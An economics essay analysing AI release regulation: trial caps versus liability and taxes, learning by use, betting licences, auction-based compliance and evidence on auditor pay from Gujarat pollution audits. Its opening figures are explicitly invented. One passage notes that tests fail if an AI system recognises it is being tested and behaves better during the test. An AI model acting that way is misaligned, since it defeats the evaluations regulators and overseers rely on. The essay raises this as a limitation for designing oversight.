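Guerreiro and colleagues give formulas but no numerical example, so these figures are invented. There are 10 million households, the product is worth $100 to each user in each period, and the long run counts three times as much as the short run. If the system is harmful, each user causes $8,000 of harm to other people per period. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance. Releasing it to a million users guarantees an answer about whether it is harmful, *α* is ½, and the developer bears none of the harm. For simplicity, the example assumes that an answer removes all doubt, although in the paper some doubt remains.

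The regulator expects $1,600 of harm per user, so each trial user has a net cost of $1,500. An answer is worth $80 per household, because there is an 80% chance that the system is safe and worth $100. The best trial has 640,000 users and an 80% chance of producing an answer. By the regulator's estimates, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Users in the short run | Expected net benefit |
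|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 10 million | −$60 billion |
| Liability for actual harm | 10 million | −$12.6 billion |
| Tax on expected harm | 980,000 | $0.91 billion |
| Two-stage rule | 640,000 | $0.96 billion |

### Where liability and taxes go wrong

Liability alone would lead the developer to choose the 640,000-user trial if it shared the regulator's estimate and could pay for any harm, because it would expect to pay $1,600 per user. But a developer that thinks the chance of harm is only 1% expects to pay $80 per user and earn $100, so it skips the trial and sells to everyone. Liability makes it withdraw a harmful system only after 10 million households have used it.

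Limited liability causes the same failure even without disagreement about the chance of harm. Suppose the developer also believes the chance is 20% but cannot pay more than its revenue. It then expects to pay $20 per user and keep $80, so it again sells to everyone.

A tax on expected harm avoids the first problem because the regulator sets it from its own estimate. At $1,600 per user, even the optimistic developer would not sell to everyone. But the developer sees a 99% chance of a good trial result, while the regulator sees an 80% chance. The developer therefore values the result more and runs a trial about 50% larger than the regulator wants. Raising the tax to about $1,960 would reduce this developer's trial to 640,000 users, but it would also reduce the trial of a developer that shares the regulator's view to about 420,000. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer believes,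 and a developer that wants a lower tax has a reason to pretend to be worried.

In this example, however, the oversized trial costs only about $50 million compared with the best one. Collecting a tax of $1,600 on a product that sells for $100 is a bigger practical difficulty. The case against relying on liability is therefore much stronger than the case against taxing expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work well where developers know much more than regulators, largely agree with them about the risks, and can be made to pay.

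### Why the regulator need not know what developers believe

Under the two-stage rule, the regulator caps the trial at 640,000 users, a number it calculates entirely from its own estimates. Developers at least as optimistic as the regulator want more users than that, so they all stop at the cap. The regulator approves the system if the trial shows it is safe and withdraws it if the trial shows it is harmful. It also withdraws the system if the trial is inconclusive, because it still expects more harm than benefit. The system therefore has only a 64% chance of full release, although the regulator thinks it is 80% likely to be safe.

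A tax could achieve the same result if it took all the developer's gains unless the trial was exactly the right size, but that would in effect be a limit. A cap also cannot make an unusually cautious developer run a trial as large as the regulator wants.

The two-stage rule is optimal given the regulator's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the developer's 1% estimate is correct, requiring a trial costs society about $0.8 billion more than immediate release. If the regulator's 20% estimate is correct, immediate release under liability costs about $13.6 billion more than the two-stage rule. The trial is therefore better on average if the regulator has more than about a 5% chance of being right.

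The model also assumes that the trial's results are public. In practice, the developer will usually hold the data, and an auditor will have to establish what happened. Suppose the auditor never raises false alarms but misses some harmful systems. In the example, a clean result justifies full release only if the auditor's detection rate is above about 95%. At 90%, a system with a clean result still has a 2.4% chance of being harmful, so full release carries $195 of expected harm for a benefit of $100.

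In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded instead that approval after a trial was not enough. In their model, developers chose how novel their systems would be, and would still build systems that were too risky. They recommended mandatory trials combined with liability. The 2026 version starts with a system that already exists, so its result does not show that trials alone would give developers the right incentives when they decide what to build.

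### Learning by waiting or by using

Two other models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations about speed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so society should let more industries adopt the technology as that evidence accumulates.

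In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The better technology should spread more slowly because its misuse also does more damage. These results depend heavily on the 4% discount rate. At that rate, the present value of the damage is 500 times the first year's damage if damage grows at 3.8% a year, as it does with the faster technology, and 71 times if it grows at 2.6%, as it does with the slower one. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

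Companies in this model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each industry could correct this, since everybody agrees on the probability of disaster. A single tax could not change the order in which industries adopt, and the most dangerous ones may be among the first to do so. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

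Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that the advice to wait assumes society learns about harm at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where more use makes a harm more likely to come to light. If learning requires use, delaying use also delays the evidence of harm.

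For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and society discounts the second period by 10%. Without any learning, society should adopt it if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use reveals whether the AI is harmful and society can then stop, the threshold rises to 39%, because the information gained can justify a loss in the first period. (The paper's printed formula gives 61%, but its proof implies 39%.) If society cannot stop, immediate full adoption is best only below 15%.

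Gans summarises how learning changes the best speed of adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab or with time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

"Optimists" here are people who would adopt the technology even if they could learn nothing more. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help society learn, and suggest that, if so, experiments in a few industries could be worthwhile.

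Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that learning requires use, but a small amount of use may be enough. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harm rises in proportion to adoption and reaches certainty only when everybody uses the technology. A trial is much more attractive if the first few per cent of users reveal most of what there is to know. A regulator choosing between a trial and a long wait therefore has to ask how many users it would take for a particular harm to show up.

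### Makena and the cost of withdrawal

The second stage of the rule depends on the regulator being able to withdraw a system quickly. Drug regulation in the United States shows how hard this can be. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a drug onto the market on early evidence, and the manufacturer must confirm the benefit later. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature births. The confirmatory study failed to show that it worked, according to Healio's *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval* (2023).

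The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the hearing was not held until October 2022, according to the medical news site HCPLive. Both sides and members of the public gave presentations, and an advisory committee voted. The FDA then gave both sides until March 2023 to submit further arguments. The FDA (2023) withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023, 12 years after approval. Until then, patients could receive a drug that had no confirmed benefit and could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In all earlier cases, the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug voluntarily.

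The manufacturer, Covis, asked for a delay so that patients could finish their courses and it could use up its stock. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA refused but acknowledged that some Makena was already in the supply chain. A regulator might find it harder to refuse such a delay if hospitals or banks depended on an AI system.

Makena is an imperfect comparison because the main problem was a lack of benefit, and a regulator might act faster against a serious danger. Unlike a trial, accelerated approval also does not cap the number of patients. The cap matters even more when withdrawal is slow. In the earlier example, if removing a harmful system took a tenth of the long run, the delay would cost about $1.5 billion with only the trial users exposed, but $24 billion after full release.

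In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which allows the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The act also simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval. Before approval, a manufacturer has a strong reason to start the trial quickly. Afterwards, it earns money from the drug until the trial ends, and may lose its market if the results are bad. Recruitment also becomes harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to risk receiving a placebo. If a four-year trial starts two years after approval, patients take an unconfirmed drug for six years, compared with two years if the trial is half finished at approval.

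Starting a trial early reveals problems sooner but does not guarantee that the regulator will act on them. According to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, even manufacturers that do not start their trials early will probably have an adequate opportunity to propose solutions before losing approval. An AI regulator could go further by granting permission that expires after a fixed period unless the developer produces the required evidence. Delay would then cost the developer money. The regulator could also require an auditor, a comparison group and access to the data to be in place before the first user joins.

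### Harms that a small trial cannot show

Some harms appear only when many people use a system. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm whose immediate effects look harmless but which changes behaviour more broadly once it is in general use. A trial of an AI tutor in a few schools might show whether pupils learn more, but not how exams and hiring would change if every pupil had one.

Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting *κ* be as large as the whole population. If all 10 million households had to use the system to guarantee an answer, the best trial in the earlier example would have only 64,000 users and an 8% chance of success, and its expected value would fall by 90%. If each user also added equally to the chance of an answer, as in Gans's model, no trial would be worthwhile, because each user would add $240 worth of information at a cost of $1,500.

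Their assumption that total harm is proportional to the number of users may also make trials look more informative than they are. In the 2023 version, the harm to each household rose with the square of the number of users. A trial with 6.4% of households would then cause each household only about 0.4% of the harm it would suffer after full release, and harm that small might easily go unnoticed.

A trial can also miss rare harms. If none of 640,000 trial users causes a given kind of accident, a regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 213,000. With 10 million users, that could still mean up to about 47 accidents, which may be acceptable for minor fraud but not for help with a biological weapon. The people most likely to misuse a system may also be missing from the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude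 Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a trial that could reveal risks before wider release. But a trial with vetted partners shows little about what criminals would do. A regulator would need "red-teaming" to test for that, in which experts deliberately try to make the system do harm.

A short trial can also easily miss harms that develop slowly. Guerreiro and colleagues allow the short-run harm to differ from the long-run harm, but they assume the difference is random and averages zero. If harm builds up gradually, as it might when people lose skills by relying on AI, a short trial will consistently make the system look safer than it is. A longer trial would help, but the system might be out of date before the trial ended.

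A trial is also of little use if the regulator cannot reverse it, as when model weights have been published. Guerreiro and colleagues omit the trial from the version of their model in which release is irreversible. There, the regulator permits release only if the expected benefits at least equal the expected harm.

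## Licences that make developers bet on their own tests

A developer usually knows better than a regulator how its system will do in a test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh et al., 2026) proposes using that knowledge to keep non-compliant systems off the market. A developer pays a fee to apply and picks a licence from a menu, and the value of the licence depends on how its system then performs. If the regulator sets the fee and the menu correctly, only developers that expect to do well have a reason to apply.

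### The fee and the prize

Suppose the fee is 0.9, the licence is worth 1 if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails, and the law requires a pass rate above 90%. A developer whose system passes 95% of the time expects to gain 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05, so it applies. A developer whose system passes 85% of the time expects to lose 0.05, so it does not apply, and the regulator does not need to know either system's pass rate for this to happen.

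Singh and colleagues call whatever the regulator observes in testing the evidence, which in this case is a pass or a fail. Each system has an evidence distribution, meaning the probability of each possible result. If *C* is the fee and *π*(*z*) is what a licence is worth after result *z*, a good menu has two properties:

- Obedience: E[*π*(*z*)] ≤ *C* for every non-compliant developer and every licence on the menu, so a non-compliant developer cannot expect a profit.
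- Feasibility: every compliant developer can find at least one licence for which E[*π*(*z*)] > *C*.

A menu with both properties produces a "perfect market outcome", in which all compliant developers apply and no non-compliant ones do. The term describes only who applies, and a compliant applicant can still get a bad test result by chance.

The idea comes from drug approval. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that can pay $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million from the same trial, so it has a reason to run it. If companies then ran trials for all their drugs, and there were 20 useless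 drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that final-stage trials cost $50 million. Based on their figures, testing a placebo becomes profitable at a prize of about $80 billion if the FDA requires two successful trials, $10 billion if it requires one trial with a stricter standard of proof, and $1 billion if it requires only one success in two trials.

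They also prove that when a regulator does not know how many applicants are bad, the menus with the best worst-case result are exactly those that make bluffing unprofitable. If bluffing is profitable, the result gets worse as bad applicants become more common. At 200 useless drugs for every effective one, 93% of approvals in the example would be mistakes. If bluffing is unprofitable, the worst outcome is that nobody applies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) instead assumes that the regulator knows how quality varies among potential applicants, and looks for the pass mark that best balances wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections. That assumption is reasonable for a type of drug with a long record, but a regulator of new AI systems has little basis for estimating how their quality varies.

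### Many small bets

In the one-test example, a developer at 85% that applies anyway gets the licence 85% of the time. Screening therefore depends almost entirely on the fee, which has to be 90% of what the licence is worth. Using more tests reduces both the reliance on the fee and the size of the fee.

In one of Singh and colleagues' designs, the licence starts out worth as much as the fee, and its value changes after every test. Before each test, the developer chooses a stake, *λ*. With a required pass rate of 90%, a pass multiplies the licence's value by 1 + 0.1*λ* and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.9*λ*, up to a maximum set by the size of the market. Suppose the developer stakes 0.556, so that a pass adds 5.6% and a failure halves the value:

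| True pass rate | Average change per test |
|---|---|
| 85% | −2.8% |
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | +2.8% |

The licence of the developer at 95% typically grows by about 1.7% per test, which is slower than its average growth because each failure reduces the licence's value so much. At that rate, it would reach ten times the fee after about 140 tests. For the developer at 85%, any positive *λ* loses value on average. If this developer applies anyway, its licence has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times the fee, however it bets.

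The developer could, however, obey while staking nothing. It would keep a licence worth exactly the fee, so it would lose nothing. A regulator could prevent this by setting the fee slightly above the licence's opening value.

A developer might also stop testing while the results favour it. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows which contracts are safe against this when the developer receives its whole reward at the end. The reward, as a multiple of the fee, must follow an "e-process", a running measure of evidence whose expected value for a non-compliant developer is at most 1 no matter when it stops.

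They also consider rewards that arrive in instalments and cannot be taken back, such as permission to sell to one group of customers and later to another. The regulator grants each instalment when the evidence first reaches a set level. A non-compliant developer reaches level *a* with probability at most 1/*a*, so an instalment worth *r* gives it at most *r*/*a* on average. Bluffing is therefore unprofitable if all these amounts add up to no more than the fee. Two schedules from their simulations, scaled to a fee of $10 million, are:

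| Evidence level | Early rewards | Late rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $16 million | $2 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 8 | $8 million | $64 million |

Both schedules satisfy the condition. The early schedule gets useful products to customers sooner, while the late one withholds most of the permission until the evidence is strong, which seems better for a system that could do serious harm.

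For patient developers, whose rewards lost only 0.5% of their value with each round of waiting, betting a fixed stake earned at least 98% of what a perfect strategy would earn. When rewards lost 10% per round and came late, one simple strategy earned only 63% of what a perfect strategy would. A developer in a race could therefore lose much of its reward by using a simple strategy, even if its system is safe.

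The contract also assumes that every test examines the same system. AI developers update their systems often, so the regulator would have to either restart the tests after each update or apply the old system's record to the new one. Chugg and colleagues mention related work on contracts that protect users from a provider that secretly replaces its model with a worse one.

### The mixing loophole

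In their main theorem, Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with a perfect market outcome exists exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so a system with a pass rate of exactly 90% counts as non-compliant in the first example. "Convex" means that a system that switches at random between non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The 90% rule meets this condition. For example, randomly switching between systems with pass rates of 80% and 88% gives a pass rate between the two.

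A rule with two tests may not. Suppose a medical AI must be right more than 70% of the time for each of two groups of patients:

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | No |
| B | 100% | 50% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random each time | 75% | 75% | Yes |

No menu can attract the mixture while keeping out both A and B, because a licence's expected value to the mixture is the average of its values to A and B. If the fee is 100 and a licence is worth 110 to the mixture, it must be worth at least 110 to A or B, so at least one non-compliant developer will also want it. The same is true for an honest developer with a single system that scores 75% for both groups. If each piece of evidence is one answer about one patient, that system's results look exactly like the mixture's, so the regulator cannot attract its developer without also attracting A or B.

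Limits on unfairness have the same weakness. If one system favours men and another favours women by the same amount, switching between them removes the average gap.

Singh and colleagues treat mixing as a way to game the rules, but whether it does harm depends on what the test is for. If the developer keeps switching after release, patients in both groups do get the right answer 75% of the time. But if the tests measure whether a system refuses to help with a weapon, a criminal could repeat a request until the weaker system answers. A developer could also switch between systems during the tests and then release only one of them.

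A regulator can close the loophole by counting every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. In the medical example, this would disqualify half the range of scores that the original rule allowed. Systems that score 70% for one group and 100% for the other are non-compliant, and mixing them can produce 85% for both, so the regulator would have to require the two scores to total more than 170%. A system with 84% for both groups would fail, while one with 71% and 100% would pass.

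The regulator could instead set a requirement with no loophole, such as a minimum weighted average across groups. But an average can hide poor results for a small group, which may be why the regulator wanted separate tests.

### Experiments with betting licences

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a regulator banned three patterns of results. Each pattern gave one of three outcomes a probability of 30% and the other two 35%, with a different outcome at 30% in each pattern. A developer that switched evenly among the patterns produced each outcome a third of the time. When the regulator compared the results with each banned pattern separately, the developer got a licence because its results matched none of them. When the regulator also checked for mixtures of the patterns, the licence became unprofitable, so the developer chose not to participate.

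The second experiment used systems that tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photos, 95% of the waterbirds were on a water background, so a system could do well by recognising water instead of birds. The non-compliant developer trained its system in the ordinary way, while the compliant one used a method that improves results for the group of photos on which the system does worst. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence value was 250. Once 300 photos had been used to set up the test, the compliant developer's licence grew to the maximum value, while the other developer could not recover its fee. Nearly all the difference between them came from unusual photos, such as waterbirds on land, so even thousands of easy photos would have given the regulator little evidence.

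This was a favourable case for the regulator. It knew which shortcut to worry about, and it defined non-compliance using an ordinarily trained system mixed with random guessing, so it had a good model of what it was trying to catch. An AI regulator would have no such model for a danger that nobody has seen yet.

In the third experiment, a substitute measure deterred some developers that met the regulator's limit. The regulator wanted the rate of positive predictions to differ by less than 0.6 between two groups, which is a very lenient limit. To avoid the mixing loophole, it measured the difference between individual predictions, one from each group, which overstates the difference between the group averages. Developers took part only once their true gap had fallen to 0.45, so a developer with a gap of 0.5 stayed out although it complied. Its measured difference would average 0.58 for independent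 pairs, so close to the limit that the bet is barely favourable.

### Competing for approval

A betting licence gives developers a reason to meet a standard, but the regulator still has to choose the standard. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, try to make developers exceed it by having them compete. The machine learning conference ICLR listed a version of the paper in 2026 as *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*. The scheme works as follows:

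1. The regulator sets a minimum score and offers a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its system.
3. The regulator bars systems that score below the minimum and allows the rest.
4. It pairs the approved systems at random and gives the premium to the better one in each pair.

This is an "all-pay auction", because developers cannot recover what they spent even if they lose. Without the premium, each developer would spend just enough to reach the minimum. With it, a developer's best choice is to spend

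*p* + ∫₀^*v* *z* *f*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum, *v* is what the premium is worth to that developer, and *f* describes how the value of the premium varies among developers.

For example, suppose that reaching the minimum costs $250 million, that the total value of approval and premium is spread evenly among developers up to $1 billion, and that the premium's share of that total is spread evenly from zero to half. A developer that values the premium at $100 million would then spend about $268 million on compliance, and one that values it at $300 million would spend about $361 million.

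In simulations, the auction raised participation by about 15% and spending on compliance by about 20%, compared with a minimum standard alone. These numbers come from the model's formulas, with no data on how companies behave, and 20% more spending need not mean 20% more safety. The gain also shrinks as the standard becomes more expensive. The formula gives a 19% rise in average spending when reaching the minimum costs a quarter of the largest possible value, but only 12% when it costs half. The numbers are approximate because the formula's count of rivals includes some developers that would lose money by entering.

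Bornstein and colleagues tested the assumption that compliance improves with spending. They trained image classifiers to identify gender from photos of faces. When they increased the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of how much error rates differed between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Collecting more varied data is a well-understood remedy for this kind of unfairness, but for some of the dangers of advanced AI, nobody knows what a developer should spend money on to reduce them.

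When risks are uncertain, the auction has the advantage of giving developers a reason to exceed a minimum that may later prove too low. But it rewards a system for being better than its rival, even if both are dangerous. If only a few companies compete, they might also agree to spend no more than the minimum.

The auction also handles noisy evidence less well than the betting licence. It allows for private knowledge of what approval is worth, but treats a system's score as exact and assumes that the developer and the regulator test on the same kind of data. Bornstein and colleagues leave the method of checking systems to future work, but suggest that developers could give the regulator access to the model, and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest. An auction would therefore still need auditors and a way to pay them that rewards careful work.

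### What the regulator must already know

Both schemes need a test that measures the danger. A betting licence accounts for chance in the results and for developers' private knowledge, but it cannot reveal a harm that the test does not cover, because a developer that expects to pass will apply even if its system is dangerous in some other way. The tests also have to show how the system will behave after release, and they will not do so if the system can recognise a test and behave better during it.

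The regulator also has to know roughly how much the licence is worth. If the licence in the first example is worth 2 to a developer, perhaps because being first to market would attract investors, a developer at 85% expects to gain 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8. A harder test leaves more room for error in the regulator's estimate. Suppose the fee is 10% of the estimated prize and a system must pass 22 tests in a row. A developer at 85% would succeed only 2.8% of the time, so bluffing would be profitable only if the prize were more than 3.5 times the estimate. But a compliant developer at 95% would fail two times out of three.

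Paying in advance avoids the problem of limited liability, but it helps little if the people who decide to apply are spending someone else's money. If the managers of a failing start-up bear only half of the 0.9 fee and would get the whole prize, a pass rate of 85% gives them an expected gain of 0.4. Caution, by contrast, makes applicants less willing to apply. Bates and colleagues show that menus designed for applicants who care only about average profit also deter bad applicants who dislike risk, although some good ones may stay away too.

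Another weak point is the assumption that developers know their own systems. A developer that wrongly believes its system passes 95% of the time will pay the fee, and in the one-test example it will probably get the licence. The fee gives developers a reason to test their systems before applying, but testing may not correct their overconfidence. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, overconfident developers still wanted to continue after looking at the evidence.

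Developers' ignorance of their products' flaws is especially dangerous when the regulator relaxes the test because it relies on the fee to deter bad products. If the prize is only five times the cost of applying, Bates and colleagues' approach permits a test that wrongly passes 20% of bad products, on the assumption that their makers will not apply. If the makers do not know their products are bad and apply anyway, one in five of those products reaches the market.

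If the danger proves slight, the fee is mostly a transfer from developers to the government, but society loses the products of compliant developers whom the rules kept out. Singh and colleagues also warn that the cost of proving compliance could favour large, established companies. If the danger proves greater than expected, the regulator can easily offer a stricter menu to the next applicant. Changing a licence that a developer already holds is harder, because the developer paid expecting to keep it, and others would hesitate to pay if the regulator often broke such promises. An expiring licence would avoid this problem, but it would be worth less, so the regulator might have to lower the fee to keep compliant developers interested.

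## Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings on who pays the auditor

The value of a betting licence depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and in most industries companies choose and pay their own auditors. This auditee-pays model gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. We cannot learn from formal models how much damage this does in practice, or whether another arrangement does better. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

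### How factories bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development policy, including this experiment.) The High Court responded by requiring the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm.

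*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how industrial plants in Gujarat were audited. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, could audit at most 15 plants a year and had to requalify every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

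Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had five parts:

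- Random assignment. The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund. Auditors' pay came from money that the researchers had raised, so the plant paid its auditor nothing.
- A fixed fee. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant whatever they found, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, typically about ten days after the auditor.
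- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

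Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones, a fall of roughly 80%. The regression results also give a rough idea of the detection rate:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit in back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit in auditors' reports | 16% | 33% |
| Implied detection rate, at most | 35% | 86% |

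The last row assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none, so the true rates may be lower. For comparison, a detection rate of about 60% worked best in Bova and colleagues' model.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding better auditors, which is encouraging for AI, where there are few auditors to choose from.

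### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre that helped run the study, says plants cut air and water pollution by 28%, but the article gives no such percentage and finds no clear fall in air pollution.

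The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. One common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would bring that average to about 130, still more than four times the limit of 30.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. More accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. An AI audit law that improved reports but left penalties weak might achieve little.

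Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. The rules also suit a regulator that does not know how serious a problem is, because an auditor earns the same for a clean plant as for a dirty one. The regulator can change the pollution limit if it later finds it too strict or too lax, without redesigning auditors' pay.

### Which part did the work?

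The experiment cannot show which of the five parts mattered, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If a regulator only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to their clients. If it only added back-checks, plants would still choose their auditors, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If it only assigned auditors at random and left the price below the cost of the work, auditors could not afford to take the measurements.

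Pay for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the first year, probably because plants were becoming cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year. Reports under the old rules did not change. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But the researchers had also shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were and reassigned auditors to plants, which may explain some of the jump.

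The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if someone had recently back-checked one of their other clients, perhaps because they realised more back-checks could follow.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period, the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The colleges that did the checking never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they had no business to lose by exposing an auditor. This separation may be harder to arrange for AI, where the same few organisations could end up as both auditors and back-checkers.

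### What Gujarat and India adopted

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and back-checks in 2012. They needed permission from the High Court, which had created the audit system, and did not get it until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and postponed the rest. 3ie suspects that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, held back the checks.

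Gujarat thus adopted a weaker package than the one that had worked in the experiment. Without back-checks, a plant can still bribe the auditor that the software assigns, and the regulator has no independent reading that would expose a false report. A government copying the scheme for AI would also be tempted to leave out back-checks, because assigning auditors by software is cheap and repeating their work is expensive.

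Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh moved even more slowly. They consulted on versions of the scheme, but in 2019 they still let companies certify their own compliance. The national government's Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025, require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave the fees and the method of payment to later guidelines, according to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled fund so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

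If an official's report conflicts with an auditor's, the official's normally prevails, but a senior civil servant must approve this and the government must give written reasons. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes private audits only advisory, and that companies may pay for an audit the government ignores. The power would help officials overrule a dishonest auditor, but it would also let them protect a favoured company. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

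### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many laws rely on these grades, for example by barring some pension funds from buying bonds with low ratings. Some governments want to give AI auditors the same kind of role, in which a private firm's opinion helps determine what a company may sell and to whom.

Credit rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the explanation that the spread of cheap photocopying had made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings without paying. By 2008, Standard & Poor's was charging issuers up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond. Investors want accurate ratings,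 but issuers want high ones because a high rating lets them borrow more cheaply.

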